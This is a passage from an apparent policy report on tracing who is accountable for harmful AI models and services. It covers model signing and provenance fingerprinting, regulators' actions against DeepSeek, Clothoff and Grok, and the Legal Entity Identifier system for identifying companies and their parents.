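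NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes work to add signing to Google's model site, Kaggle. Wider use of signing may depend on rules that require it, since a volunteer who uploads a fine-tuned model has little reason to sign it. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which compared software collections with Hugging Face, found that mandates increased the number of signatures and that dedicated tools improved their quality.

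Even a valid signature identifies only a model's publisher, not its operator. OpenSSF notes that the team that trains a model is generally not the team that deploys it. If a furniture shop's chatbot runs a model that NVIDIA signed, the signature identifies NVIDIA, and it is the same for every other company running that model. Anyone who re-uploads the files can also leave out the signature file.

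The original signature does not cover a quantised copy, because quantising changes the bytes. The person who made the copy can sign it, but Liu and Tsai point out that this proves only who published the copy, not that it was faithfully derived from the original. Someone who had inserted a hidden fault could sign it just as easily.

### Testing descent from the weights

When the labels are missing and the hashes don't match, an investigator can look for inherited patterns in the weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the parent's weights only slightly, whereas two models trained separately have unrelated weights even if they have the same size and design.

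*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool based on this observation. For a model with seven billion weights, the tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of the roughly 15-gigabyte download. It always samples the same positions, so it can compare the same weights in any two models of the same shape. It can also read GGUF files, which lets it link a quantised copy to the original. In one trial, on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 with its parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

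The tool combines this comparison with three others, including one that still works if someone has reordered the weights to disguise them. It then uses the results to calculate the probability that a model descends from each of 37 well-known base models. A probability of at least 0.90 counts as a match, and one from 0.50 to 0.90 as unresolved. Bin Adil and Aamir chose these cautious limits because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed match.

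The test compared each of 15 models, whose makers had documented their parentage, with eight possible parents. Of the 120 pairs, 13 were real parent–child pairs and 107 were not. The tool identified all 13 real pairs and reported no false matches. This is encouraging, but the test was small. A tool that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs would still have about a one-in-three chance of making no mistakes on 107 of them.

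A merged model has more than one parent. The tool can estimate each parent's proportion by looking for the mixture of candidate parents that best reproduces the merged model's numbers. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true proportions.

Heavy modification makes a model's descent harder to detect. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared several fingerprints and found that direct comparison of weights, one of the methods in modelDNA, gave clearly lower scores for some fine-tuned models. Exact copies also make tracing harder. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) explains that a method based on distance between weights has to choose arbitrarily between a true parent and its copies. If three accounts host the same files, the weights can show which model a fine-tune came from but not which account supplied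 it.

A similarity score is also hard to interpret without scores from unrelated models to compare it with. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by measuring how widely certain weights were spread in each layer, and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, and the group's analysis disappeared from the web. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days until someone compared it with scores for unrelated pairs, which are typically between 0.3 and 0.7. No neutral party could repeat the analysis.

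### Testing descent from the outputs

Tests on weights can't be used when the suspected copy runs behind a website. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that needs only the model's answers. Unlike the equality tests used on commercial endpoints, which check whether two models are the same, it checks whether a model is unusually similar to a possible parent, even after someone has changed it.

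The tester sends thousands of short random prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent, and counts how often both produce the same next token. The tester then repeats the comparison between the suspect and control models, which have a similar purpose but are not its ancestors. The tester concludes that the suspect descends from the possible parent only if the two agree significantly more often than the suspect does with every control. A correction for multiple comparisons keeps the overall risk of a chance result at 5%.

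For example, suppose a suspect model agrees with its possible parent on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts (50%) and with the most similar control on 1,200 (40%). A gap that wide would almost never arise by chance. If the control agreed on 1,440 prompts (48%), the gap would be too small to rule out chance.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 Hugging Face models. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the parents it named were correct (precision), and it found 80% to 90% of the real parent–child pairs (recall). When the tester chose a particular parent to check in advance, precision was close to 100%.

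Sending more prompts made the accusations less reliable. With 30,000 prompts, the gap between 50% and 48% in the example would be statistically significant, but it could exist because both models had learned from similar text. More data can show that two models are slightly more alike than the others without showing that one came from the other. The choice of controls matters for the same reason. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls on their more varied set of models, precision fell below 10%. A coding model, for instance, needs other coding models as controls.

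The largest models in these trials had four billion weights, far fewer than the models behind major services, so the error rates may not apply to those larger models. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that the person who modified the model was not trying to evade the test.

### Where the trail ends

Weight tests cannot detect distillation, because the new model starts from its own weights and learns only from the original's text. Researchers have begun to test for it in other ways. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) trains one stand-in model on the suspected teacher's text and another on the student's, then compares which internal components the two stand-ins use. The method classified every case correctly in a trial with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and a single small model family as the students. *Watermark Basins* (2026) looks for traces of a watermark that the original developer put in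 its model's text. The test ranks the developer's secret key against a bank of 1,000 keys, and its false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen limit on models that had not been distilled from watermarked text. It works only if the developer was already watermarking its text when the distillation took place.

Anonymous uploaders are a more ordinary obstacle. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users in 2025, and an account name need not match a registered company or a real person's name. A court could order the site to hand over any email address or connection records it holds, but these can lead to a disposable account. The investigator might then know which repository a harmful model came from but not whom to sue.

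If someone runs a copy on private hardware, investigators may have no evidence to examine. A person who downloads a model and uses it at home to write scam messages needs no account, host or payment to keep it running. The victims see only the messages, which are often too short to fingerprint and may have been edited or machine-translated. Police could identify the model from its files within minutes, but only after finding the person and seizing the computer.

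### The dispute over the original developer's responsibility

In each of these cases the investigator may still know who made the original model. Some people argue that this developer should answer for what its copies do because it is the only party that can be found, and it usually has some money. It also chose to publish the weights, which nobody can recall once others have downloaded them, so the last chance to test the model and prevent the harm was before release. If the developer bears no responsibility, the victim of an untraceable copy has no remedy.

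Open-source developers reply that this punishes the party with no control over use. A developer that publishes weights can't see who is running them, stop them or make them install a better version, whereas a company that runs its own model can block a user or correct a fault overnight. Liability for every copy would also give developers who publish under their own names a reason to publish anonymously or not at all. The disagreement came up in California in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care that derivatives did not cause critical harm. Open-source developers were among its opponents, and the governor vetoed it.

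A developer's one means of influence over later users is its licence, and there is evidence that this achieves little. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced models from Hugging Face into applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Some AI licences ban uses such as surveillance, but only 4.2% of the steps from a model with this kind of licence to an application kept the licence. Of the 321 applications with a known licence that used the coding model StarCoder, 314 had dropped its terms. These figures describe only labels. A ban may still bind a user whose copy no longer mentions it, but a developer can hardly enforce the ban against people it cannot find.

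A developer's lack of control over later use is a better excuse for some harms than for others. Because the original weights stay public, an investigator can often give the original and modified versions the same prompts. If only the modified version produces the harmful answer, the modifier seems more to blame. If both do, the developer released a model with that fault, and its lack of control is a weaker excuse. The hardest case is a fine-tune that removes the developer's safety training, because the developer did not make the change but could have foreseen that someone would. Whether that is enough for liability is a legal question, and the EU, for instance, gives some open-source models lighter duties.

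Parties other than the original developer are also often within reach. Airbnb's support assistant runs on modified Qwen models, and an American customer would find it much easier to sue Airbnb than Alibaba. The argument for pursuing the original developer is strongest when the operator is an anonymous individual and weakest when a company offers the service under its own brand.

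## Finding the company behind a product name

Many AI products don't share a name with any company, so an investigator starts with only the product's name and a web address. Public documents are often enough to identify the legal entity that runs the service, and a journalist or claimant can check most of them in an afternoon.

### Where to look

The search starts with what the operator has published about itself and moves on to records that other people keep.

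| Where to look | What it shows | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | The company that the operator presents as the other party to the user's contract | Nobody |
| Privacy notice | The data controller, meaning the company that decides why and how the service uses personal data | Nobody in advance; a data-protection authority if it investigates |
| App-store page | The seller, meaning the holder of the developer account | The store |
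| EU representative | An address in the EU that accepts letters for a foreign company | Nobody in advance, but the representative can confirm it |
| Payment record | The business that received the money | The bank or payment firm that opened its account |
| Domain record | The registrar, often the web host, and sometimes the owner | The registrar, which may check only an email address or phone number |
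| Company register | Whether the company exists, with its number, registered office and status | Depends on the country; some registries file whatever a company sends them |

Terms of service and privacy notices are weak proof that a company exists, because an operator can invent a name or copy the text from another site. They are stronger evidence that an existing company offers the service, because a firm that names itself as the user's contracting party can hardly deny it later. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a controller to give its identity and contact details, so leaving them out is a breach.

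Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, an app store must collect a trader's name, address, proof of identity, payment account and any company-register number before it lets the trader sell to EU consumers. It must make its best efforts to confirm these details, and buyers can see the name and address. However, the trader may be a publisher that handles the app for somebody else, and a service that exists only as a website has no store page.

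A company outside the EU that offers services to people in the EU must normally appoint a representative there in writing. The AI Act puts a similar duty on non-EU providers of high-risk systems. The representative receives letters and deals with the authorities, but generally does not pay the company's fines.

Payment records can be the best evidence in the search. A card statement shows a merchant's name, which may belong to a front company or a payment intermediary. The bank that opened the merchant's account had to identify its customer under anti-money-laundering rules, so its file should name a real company and a real person. An outsider needs a court order or police help to see that file, and it may not exist if users pay in cryptocurrency. Domain records have been less useful since 2018, when registrars began hiding most owners' details in response to the GDPR. They still show the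 registrar, which has a customer account for the domain.

The company register comes last because searching it requires a company name. It can prove that a company exists, but it rarely lists the company's products, so the link between product and company has to come from one of the other sources. Ownership registers may identify the people behind the company, and the database of Legal Entity Identifiers may identify its parent company.

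### When two sources disagree

Suppose an AI tutoring app's terms list an Irish company, its privacy notice an American one, and its app-store page a Cypriot one. All three may be right if the Irish company signs the contracts, the American one decides how to use the data, and the Cypriot one collects the money. The investigator should then record each company and its role. A parent would complain to the American company about a child's data, but would start with the other two for a refund.

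Two sources conflict only when they name different companies for the same role. Often one source is out of date, because companies restructure and forget to update old pages. The version in force when the harm happened is the relevant one, so the investigator should save dated copies of every page before contacting the operator, who can edit them. The company register can show whether one of the companies had already closed when the harm happened. If the conflict remains, a record that an outsider checked deserves more weight than the operator's own text, and a claimant can write to both companies. If a company confirms that it runs the service, the question is settled, and a company that denies it may name the one that does.

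### DeepSeek, whose companies said they were not in Italy

The companies behind DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, were easy to identify because two of them have DeepSeek in their registered names. On January 28, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, sent questions to Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence and Beijing DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence. It asked which personal data the companies collected, on what legal basis, and whether they kept it in China, according to its press release *IA* (2025).

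According to the order that followed, Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the companies replied on January 29 that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. When officials checked the next day, the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked and existing users could log in. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and the authority decided that DeepSeek was doing so. That same day, two days after its first letter, it ordered both companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

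The search used several of the sources in the table. The privacy notice was only in English and gave China as the location of the data. The store pages showed that the companies had done part of what they claimed. DeepSeek also had no EU representative, which the authority counted as a separate breach. Official papers need checking too. The order lists the same Beijing address for both companies and names both as controllers without specifying each one's role. Its English translation omits the Beijing company from the finding of unlawful processing, but the Italian original includes it. Both versions date the privacy notice to December 2025, ten months after the order.

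The authority ordered two companies in China to stop, although the headline of its press release, Garante's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says it "blocks" DeepSeek. Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, in the business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, reports that the website and apps already installed on phones kept working. The authority wrote to an association of Italian internet providers to point out the offence, but Italian law gave it no power to make them block the site, although other laws require providers to block illegal betting and pirated films. The providers therefore blocked nothing, and the authority considered asking parliament for a new law.

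The order has no end date, and the authority opened a fuller investigation alongside it. Beeble's *The Digital Kill Switch* (2026), a company blog post, describes the authority as still seeking powers to block deepfake platforms.

### Clothoff, whose company is in the British Virgin Islands

Clothoff is a "nudify" service, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. It had more than three million users in November 2024, according to the radio station New Jersey 101.5. The company behind it is AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd. in the British Virgin Islands. Nothing in the company's name suggests the product, so a search of the company register for "Clothoff" would not have found it.

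Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, records that the Garante sent this company a formal request for information on August 6, 2025. By then the service had been causing harm for about two years. A lawsuit in New Jersey alleges that people used it in September 2023 to make sexual images of 21 girls in Spain, aged 11 to 17. The Garante already knew the company's name when it sent the request, and took another eight weeks to issue an order.

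On October 1, the Italian data protection authority declared that the company behind ClothOff was using personal data unlawfully and restricted that use for Italian users with immediate effect (Liguori and Ciapparelli, 2025). It found that the service did not effectively keep out minors or stop users uploading photographs of children, lacked proper safeguards for the data of the people pictured, and had a barely visible "Fake" watermark. According to datenschutz notizen, a German data-protection blog, the order rests on the same GDPR power as the one against DeepSeek. It therefore has the same weakness, because the company ordered to stop is abroad. In its summary of its 2025 work, the authority still describes the restriction as provisional (Garante, 2026).

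The New Jersey case has gone further in identifying who is behind the service. A 17-year-old sued in October 2025 over a fake nude that a classmate had allegedly made from her Instagram photo when she was 14. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports that the complaint lists the British Virgin Islands company and two siblings in Minsk, Belarus, who allegedly developed and run the service. The Guardian had linked the siblings to Clothoff. Most victims of such services never get the names of both a company and the people believed to be in charge of it.

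Her lawyer, Shane Vogt, had first sued people who used the service, partly to learn what had happened and which images they had used. Those defendants might have had receipts or account details that pointed to the operator. But the claims relied partly on federal child-pornography law, and Vogt told Indicator that people in that position invoke their Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate themselves, which makes it extremely difficult to get information from them.

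Indicator expects the defendants' location to be the biggest obstacle. A US court cannot normally proceed until the claimant has formally delivered the court papers to the defendants, and American courts disagree about whether email is enough. Stanford Fair Use's *Smart Study Co., LTD v. Shenzhenshixindajixieyouxiangongsi* (2025) describes a case about counterfeit "Baby Shark" toys in which a South Korean company emailed its lawsuit to dozens of businesses in China. Most never answered and lost by default, but two objected, and an appeals court ruled for them in December 2025. The Fashion Law's *A U.S. Court Just Made It Harder to Sue China-Based Counterfeiters* explains that where the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on delivering court papers abroad, applies, claimants must use its methods, which do not include email to China.

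That court's rulings do not bind the court in New Jersey. Another federal court allowed service by email and website because the claimants had shown that the foreign defendant was likely to receive the papers, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. Clothoff sent Fox News a statement about the lawsuit, claiming that nobody could use its service to make child sexual abuse material. Somebody behind the service is evidently reading messages from the press, which might help a claimant argue that Clothoff is also likely to receive court papers sent electronically.

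The family was still in court in 2026. They want the website taken offline and its content deleted. If the defendants never appear, the court will probably issue a default judgment. The judgment would be hard to collect from an offshore company, but the family could show it to the businesses that keep the site online.

### Grok, where there were several companies to choose from

The companies behind Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, were already known, but regulators had to decide which of them should answer for the images it produced. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to undress people in photographs. This resulted in at least 23,000 sexual images of children, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. The developer was xAI, through X.AI LLC. The data controller for X's users in the EU was X Internet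 Unlimited Company, in Dublin, according to Aaj TV's *UK privacy watchdog launches investigation into Grok* (2026), a Reuters report.

Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, confirmed on January 7 that it had contacted both companies and opened formal investigations into them on February 3 (ICO, 2026). It planned to examine the Grok model's design and safeguards as well as how people's data had been used on X. Ireland's regulator announced an inquiry into only the Dublin company on February 17, covering the creation and publication of the images on X (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The regulators probably made different choices because they were investigating different questions. The Dublin company is responsible for X's European users, so an inquiry into what appeared on X can be limited to that company, but an inquiry into how Grok was built also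 needs to include the developer.

In the EU, which company is responsible also affects which regulator acts. The authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment takes the lead, so Italy worked with Ireland on Grok, according to Reuters' *Italy’s privacy watchdog warns Grok over deepfake AI content*. DeepSeek had no EU establishment, so Italy was able to act alone within two days.

While the regulators were making these choices, SpaceX bought xAI, which also owned X. The sale took place in February 2026, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), a French digest of a Wired story. A company remains the same legal entity when its shares change hands, so the Irish inquiry still had the right target. But the sale may have increased the possible fine, because regulators can count the turnover of a whole corporate group.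 The British maximum is £17.5 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The developer also changed its name to SpaceX Super Intelligence. An investigator can trace a renamed company by its register number, which normally stays the same.

Oregon and Virginia sued Grok's new owner, SpaceX, along with X and SpaceX Super Intelligence, on November 23, 2026, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). The states allege that executives at a subsidiary allowed sexual deepfakes in order to win users for Grok. Many of the images date from before SpaceX bought the business. Because of limited liability, the states may have to show that SpaceX itself did something wrong or took over xAI's liabilities. New Mexico also sued Elon Musk personally, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).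 That claim does not depend on which company owned Grok at the time, but the state will have to prove Musk's own part in the decisions.

None of this has produced a final ruling on who was responsible, and the state lawsuits have only begun. The European Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act in January 2026, and in December Vergnolle was still treating it as a test of whether the Commission would enforce the law.

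### Acting without the operator

When the operator is out of reach, a regulator or claimant can turn to the companies that connect it to its users. App stores can remove its app, web hosts can close its account, payment firms can stop processing its payments, and internet providers can block its address. This often takes less investigation, because these companies are known by name and usually have an office in a country with working courts. Clothoff's operators also offered the service through automated accounts on the messaging app Telegram, so the New Jersey claimant added Telegram as a nominal defendant, according to India Weekly. Claimants typically name a nominal defendant so that a court's order will bind it, without accusing it of the main wrong.

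Many companies act without an order, and X, Discord, Google and YouTube have all banned Clothoff. These bans make a service harder to find, but anyone who knows the web address can still visit it, and the operator can register a new address within minutes. A new address also gets around a block by internet providers, and users can avoid the block themselves with a virtual private network, software that makes them appear to be in another country. Blocking can still reduce use substantially, because many people will not take the trouble. However, blocking one server can mistakenly cut off other sites that share it, which affects people who have done nothing wrong.

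Blocking a product also lets a government act without deciding which company is responsible. European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok, which they could do without choosing between X and xAI. French police could raid X's Paris offices, but they would not have that option against a company with no offices in France.

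Other cases focus on the people and institutions nearest the harm. The Italian authority Garante warned users of deepfake services in its *Delibera 18 dicembre 2025* (2026). More than a dozen Pennsylvania parents and their daughters sued a private school and several AI companies they could not name, according to Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*. They allege that the school did nothing while male students made hundreds of sexual images of at least 59 girls. The school is the only defendant they can be sure of finding, but the lawsuit may help them identify the others.

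### The EU's ban on nudification apps

The AI Act has banned AI nudification apps since December 2, 2026. Breaking one of the Act's bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with staff, customers and a reputation has reason to take this seriously, though it may also fight such laws in court. xAI went to court over a Minnesota law that allows fines against companies whose technology lets users make nude images of real people. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that a federal judge let the state enforce the law in September 2026 while the case continues.

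A fine has no effect on an operator nobody can identify, but the ban also gives authorities other powers. The AI Act relies on the EU's general law on product safety checks, which requires every member state, at a minimum, to let its authorities demand information from businesses in the supply chain about who owns a website. If a service poses a serious risk and nothing else will work, authorities must also be able to order the removal of the offending content and, if that fails, require internet companies to restrict access to the site. The last power is close to the one that Italy's data-protection authority lacked against DeepSeek.

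Whether authorities will use these powers is less certain. In Italy, according to Liguori and Ciapparelli, the national cybersecurity agency is responsible for penalising breaches of the AI Act, not the data-protection authority that has already pursued Clothoff. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has. The Grok case supports enforcing existing rules, because the companies were known from the start and the law already applied to them. That argument is weaker for services like Clothoff, where existing law produced an order that nobody could enforce and a blocking power would have helped.

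The ban should also make it easier to put pressure on hosts and payment firms. A hosting company in the EU generally isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but it can lose that protection if it learns of the material and does nothing. A host that receives a well-documented notice about a banned app would find it harder to claim that it didn't know about the app or that the app's legality is debatable.

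Choosing the right target would still require some investigation. The New Jersey complaint alleges that several other nudify services run on Clothoff's API. If so, blocking Clothoff's web address would leave those services working, but closing the API's hosting account would stop them all until the operator found another host.

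## Identifying companies and their parents: the Legal Entity Identifier

A company's name and register number identify it within one country. An investigator tracing a chatbot from an Irish contracting company to its American owner has to move between registers that use different numbers and seldom refer to each other. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies one legal entity in a free, public, worldwide database, and a company keeps the same code wherever it does business. Each record can also list the company's parent, so in principle an investigator could use the database to get from the company named in a chatbot's terms of service to the top of its corporate group.

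### A code that came out of the 2008 crisis

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, it consisted of thousands of legal entities in dozens of countries. Another bank might have had some contracts with Lehman Brothers International (Europe) in London and others with Lehman Brothers Special Financing in New York. Its computer systems might have recorded these entities under different spellings, abbreviations and internal codes. To find out how much that bank stood to lose, a regulator first had to work out which names belonged to Lehman. Nobody could do this quickly for one bank, let alone for the whole market.

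G20 leaders backed a shared identifier in response, and the first codes appeared in 2012. The system has three tiers. The top tier is the Regulatory Oversight Committee, a group of public authorities from around the world. It supervises the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), as GLEIF's then chief executive explained in WatersTechnology's *GLEIF Says Program 'Will Maintain Quality in LEI Pool'*. GLEIF, a Swiss non-profit, accredits the issuers, checks their work and publishes the database. The issuers, which numbered 40 in August 2026, sell the codes. They include Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange and France's national statistics office.

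A company applies to an issuer for an LEI, giving its name, address, register number and parents. The issuer checks these against the company register and other public sources, then publishes the record. The fee is usually well under $100 a year. Issuers compete for customers, and a company can switch issuers without changing its LEI. Some firms that already check their customers' identities can also help with applications. *GLEIF appoints eMudhra Validation Agent to strengthen corporate identity trust* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that the digital-identity company eMudhra will use its existing customer checks to help organisations get and keep LEIs.

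### Taking a code apart

OpenAI Ireland Limited, which contracts with ChatGPT users in the EU, has the code 9845004F11A8N695DD79, according to LEI Register's *OPENAI IRELAND LIMITED*. The first four characters, 9845, identify the issuer that assigned the code. The next 14 identify the company, and the last two are check digits, which catch typing errors. The company's country, industry and owner are in the record, not in the code.

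Anyone can test the check digits by hand. The method, called MOD 97-10, has two steps.

1. Replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35. In this code F becomes 15, A becomes 10, N becomes 23 and each D becomes 13, which gives 9845004151110823695131379.
2. Divide the result by 97. A valid code leaves a remainder of 1.

The number has 25 digits, too many for most calculators, but you can divide it in pieces by writing each remainder in front of the next piece.

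| Next piece of the number | With the last remainder in front | Remainder after dividing by 97 |
|---|---|---|
| 984500415 | 984500415 | 79 |
| 1110823 | 791110823 | 66 |
| 6951313 | 666951313 | 71 |
| 79 | 7179 | 1 |

The final remainder is 1, so the code is valid. To choose the check digits, the issuer ran the same calculation with 00 in the last two places, got a remainder of 19, and subtracted it from 98 to get 79.

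A real typing error shows how the test works. In *Forty-five days before the LEI becomes the US entity standard* (2026), the consultancy Tesseract Academy compared American regulators' records with the LEI database. It found that a Voya investment fund had reported its code, 254900FKI2RDASVD0175, to the SEC with the digit 1 in place of the letter I. The mistyped code leaves a remainder of 69. The SEC doesn't run the test, so it published the error.

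Passing the test shows only that a code is well formed. Eleven of the codes that funds reported to the SEC passed but did not exist in the database. A valid code can also belong to the wrong company. The SEC's register lists SunAmerica Series Trust, a group of funds, under the LEI of the firm that manages its investments. The register of the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, lists Associated Bank under the LEI of its holding company. This kind of error could easily mislead someone looking for the accountable entity, because the code is real and leads to a related company that may not carry the duty. Such errors seem uncommon, at least among funds. Tesseract Academy could compare 12,604 fund series across the two sources, and the codes disagreed for 100.

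### Who is who, and who owns whom

The database has two levels of information. Level 1, which GLEIF describes as "who is who", contains a company's legal name, address, legal form and register number. OpenAI Ireland's record lists the Irish company number 737350, an address in Dublin and a creation date of March 24, 2023. At the end of June 2026, issuers had fully confirmed 87.9% of records against official public sources, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026). The rest depend at least partly on what the company told the issuer. Some entities, including certain funds and trusts, do not have to register locally, so the issuer may have nothing to check their details against.

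Level 2 data, which GLEIF began collecting in May 2017, records "who owns whom". A company must report its direct parent and its ultimate parent, the one at the top of the group. Under the accounting definition used here, a parent is a company that includes the other company's figures in its consolidated accounts, a single set of accounts for a whole group. In most cases the parent also controls the other company.

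A cloud company that owned 30% of an AI developer would usually not count as its parent, however much influence it had. Individuals don't count as parents either, so the database doesn't help identify the people who control a company. Beneficial-ownership registers are meant for that purpose.

Level 2 data is harder to check than Level 1 data. By June 2026, issuers had used public sources to fully confirm 51.2% of the links to direct parents with their own LEIs, and to partly confirm 6.2%. For the other 42.6%, they relied only on what the company told them. This is partly because many private groups don't have to publish consolidated accounts, and a company register may list shareholders without showing which of them consolidates the company.

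### Proving that someone acts for a company

LEIs are public, so a fraudster can put Apple's LEI on an invoice, and checking the code will not reveal the fraud because the code is valid. GLEIF addresses this with the verifiable LEI (vLEI), a digitally signed credential that lets a person or program prove that it acts for the holder of an LEI. The vLEI relies on pairs of keys, like the signatures that publishers put on model files, but each signature can also be traced back to GLEIF.

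1. GLEIF approves an organisation as a vLEI issuer and signs a credential for it.
2. The vLEI issuer checks that a company's LEI record is current, confirms the identity and authority of the people who represent the company, and signs a credential for the company.
3. Named people in the company receive their own credentials, which state their role, such as chief executive or purchasing manager.
4. When one of them signs a document, the recipient's software checks each signature in turn, from the person to the company to the vLEI issuer to GLEIF. It also checks that nobody has revoked any of the credentials.

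If a reseller's purchasing manager signs a hosting contract this way, the cloud host learns at once which legal entity is its customer and that the signer has authority to buy on the reseller's behalf. It doesn't learn whether the reseller is honest, whether it has any money, who owns it, or what it will do with the model. The host's customer file would still be much better evidence than an email address and a card payment.

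Organizations are still developing uses for the vLEI. TrustAsia, a certificate company that GLEIF has approved as a vLEI issuer, plans to explore using it for signed PDFs and for Content Credentials, labels that record where a picture or other file came from, according to Asset Servicing Times' *GLEIF qualifies TrustAsia as vLEI Issuer*. GLEIF also wants to use the vLEI to link AI agents to whoever delegated authority to them, McConvey reports in *GLEIF brings verifiable LEI framework to question of AI governance* (2026).

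### How many codes are up to date

The database had 3,106,013 active LEIs at the end of June 2026, including 91,955 that issuers had added in the previous three months. By August the total was 3,157,150, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026). In mid-2019 it was just over 1.4 million (A-Team Insight, 2019).

"Active" means that the company still exists, even if its record is out of date. When a company closes, its LEI becomes "retired". Companies are supposed to renew their LEI every year, when the issuer checks the details again. If a company doesn't renew, its record lapses. The code still identifies the same company, but nobody has confirmed the details since the last renewal, so the record might show an old address or a parent that has since sold the company.

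In August 2026 the database had 1,195,418 lapsed records. Dividing by the number of active LEIs gives the lapse rate:

1,195,418 ÷ 3,157,150 = 37.9%

LEI Worldwide's *LEI renewal* (2026) gives almost the same figure for April, 38%. The company, which sells LEIs, adds that the number of lapsed records has risen every month for four years, from about 720,000 in early 2022.

GLEIF also publishes a renewal rate, which was 57.1% at the end of June, when 62% of active codes were up to date. The 62% figure is higher because it includes new codes, which can't lapse during their first year. Without the 361,173 codes that issuers had added over the previous 12 months, 1,565,804 of the remaining 2,744,840 were up to date, or 57%. The renewal rate is therefore the better guide to whether companies renew their codes after the first year.

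Lapse rates vary widely by country. LEI Worldwide calculated rates of 97% for China, 60% for the United States, 55% for the United Kingdom, 22% for Germany and 15% for India. Other data support the American figure. Tesseract Academy counted 202,698 lapsed American records in August, which is about 60% of the roughly 335,000 active American codes GLEIF had at the end of June. Tesseract Academy reported a lower rate, 56.6%, because it divided by all American records, including those of companies that had closed.

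India's lapse rate makes its record look somewhat better than it is. Kech (2026), GLEIF's chief executive, reports on the GLEIF blog that the number of Indian LEIs grew by 49.2% in 2025. About a third of India's codes at the end of that year were therefore too new to have lapsed. The renewal rate, which excludes these new codes, was 78.5% in India. This means that about 21% of the codes that could have lapsed had done so, about half the worldwide share of 43%.

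LEI Worldwide blames lapses on ordinary office mistakes, such as sending reminders to someone who has left or giving only one person the login. It also suggests that because the United States and Britain have the most providers, providers there compete to sell new codes and neglect renewals. That explanation is hard to reconcile with GLEIF's report, which ranks the United States as its second least competitive market. Another possible reason is that many companies needed an LEI for a single transaction and lost nothing by letting it lapse.

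GLEIF's quality scores don't reflect the problem of lapsed records. The issuers' average score for August 2026 was 99.99, but GLEIF calculates it from automated checks, which a record correctly marked as lapsed evidently passes. An investigator should check a record's renewal date before relying on anything else in it.

### Why companies get an LEI

Companies mostly get an LEI because a financial rule requires one. LEI Worldwide's *Global LEI Regulations* (2026) has 122 entries for the EU and 60 for the United States, though some are drafts or rules that make the code optional. The best-known is the EU's "no LEI, no trade" rule, which since January 2018 has barred investment firms in the EU from trading for clients that are eligible for an LEI but don't have one. The number of LEIs worldwide roughly doubled in 2017 as companies prepared for the rule.

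India's central bank attached the requirement to loans, which many more companies need. It phased in the rule, and by the last stage, borrowers with a total bank exposure of ₹10 crore (100 million rupees, a little over $1 million) or more needed an LEI to renew or increase their credit after April 30, 2024 (GLEIF, 2024). In March 2026 the central bank also made the code compulsory for everyone in the financial markets it regulates, according to Kech's *The LEI in Numbers* (2026). India now has about 369,000 active codes, more than any other country. A company that lets its code lapse may have trouble with its next loan, which is probably the main reason so many Indian companies renew.

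The LEI became the common identifier of nine US financial agencies, including the SEC, on October 1, 2026, under a rule published in the Federal Register (2026). The rule does not change any company's reporting duties until the agencies act further. According to GLEIF, they have up to two years to write the standard into their own rules.

Tesseract Academy downloaded the SEC's register of 981,355 entities in August 2026 and found that every entry had a field for an LEI, but only 773 were filled in. Of these, 667 contained valid codes. The others included telephone numbers, names and, in 35 cases, "N/A". Apple has had an LEI since 2012, but its field was blank. The SEC already had many of the missing codes. In a single quarter, 1,973 funds had given their LEIs on other forms, but the register showed only 12 of them.

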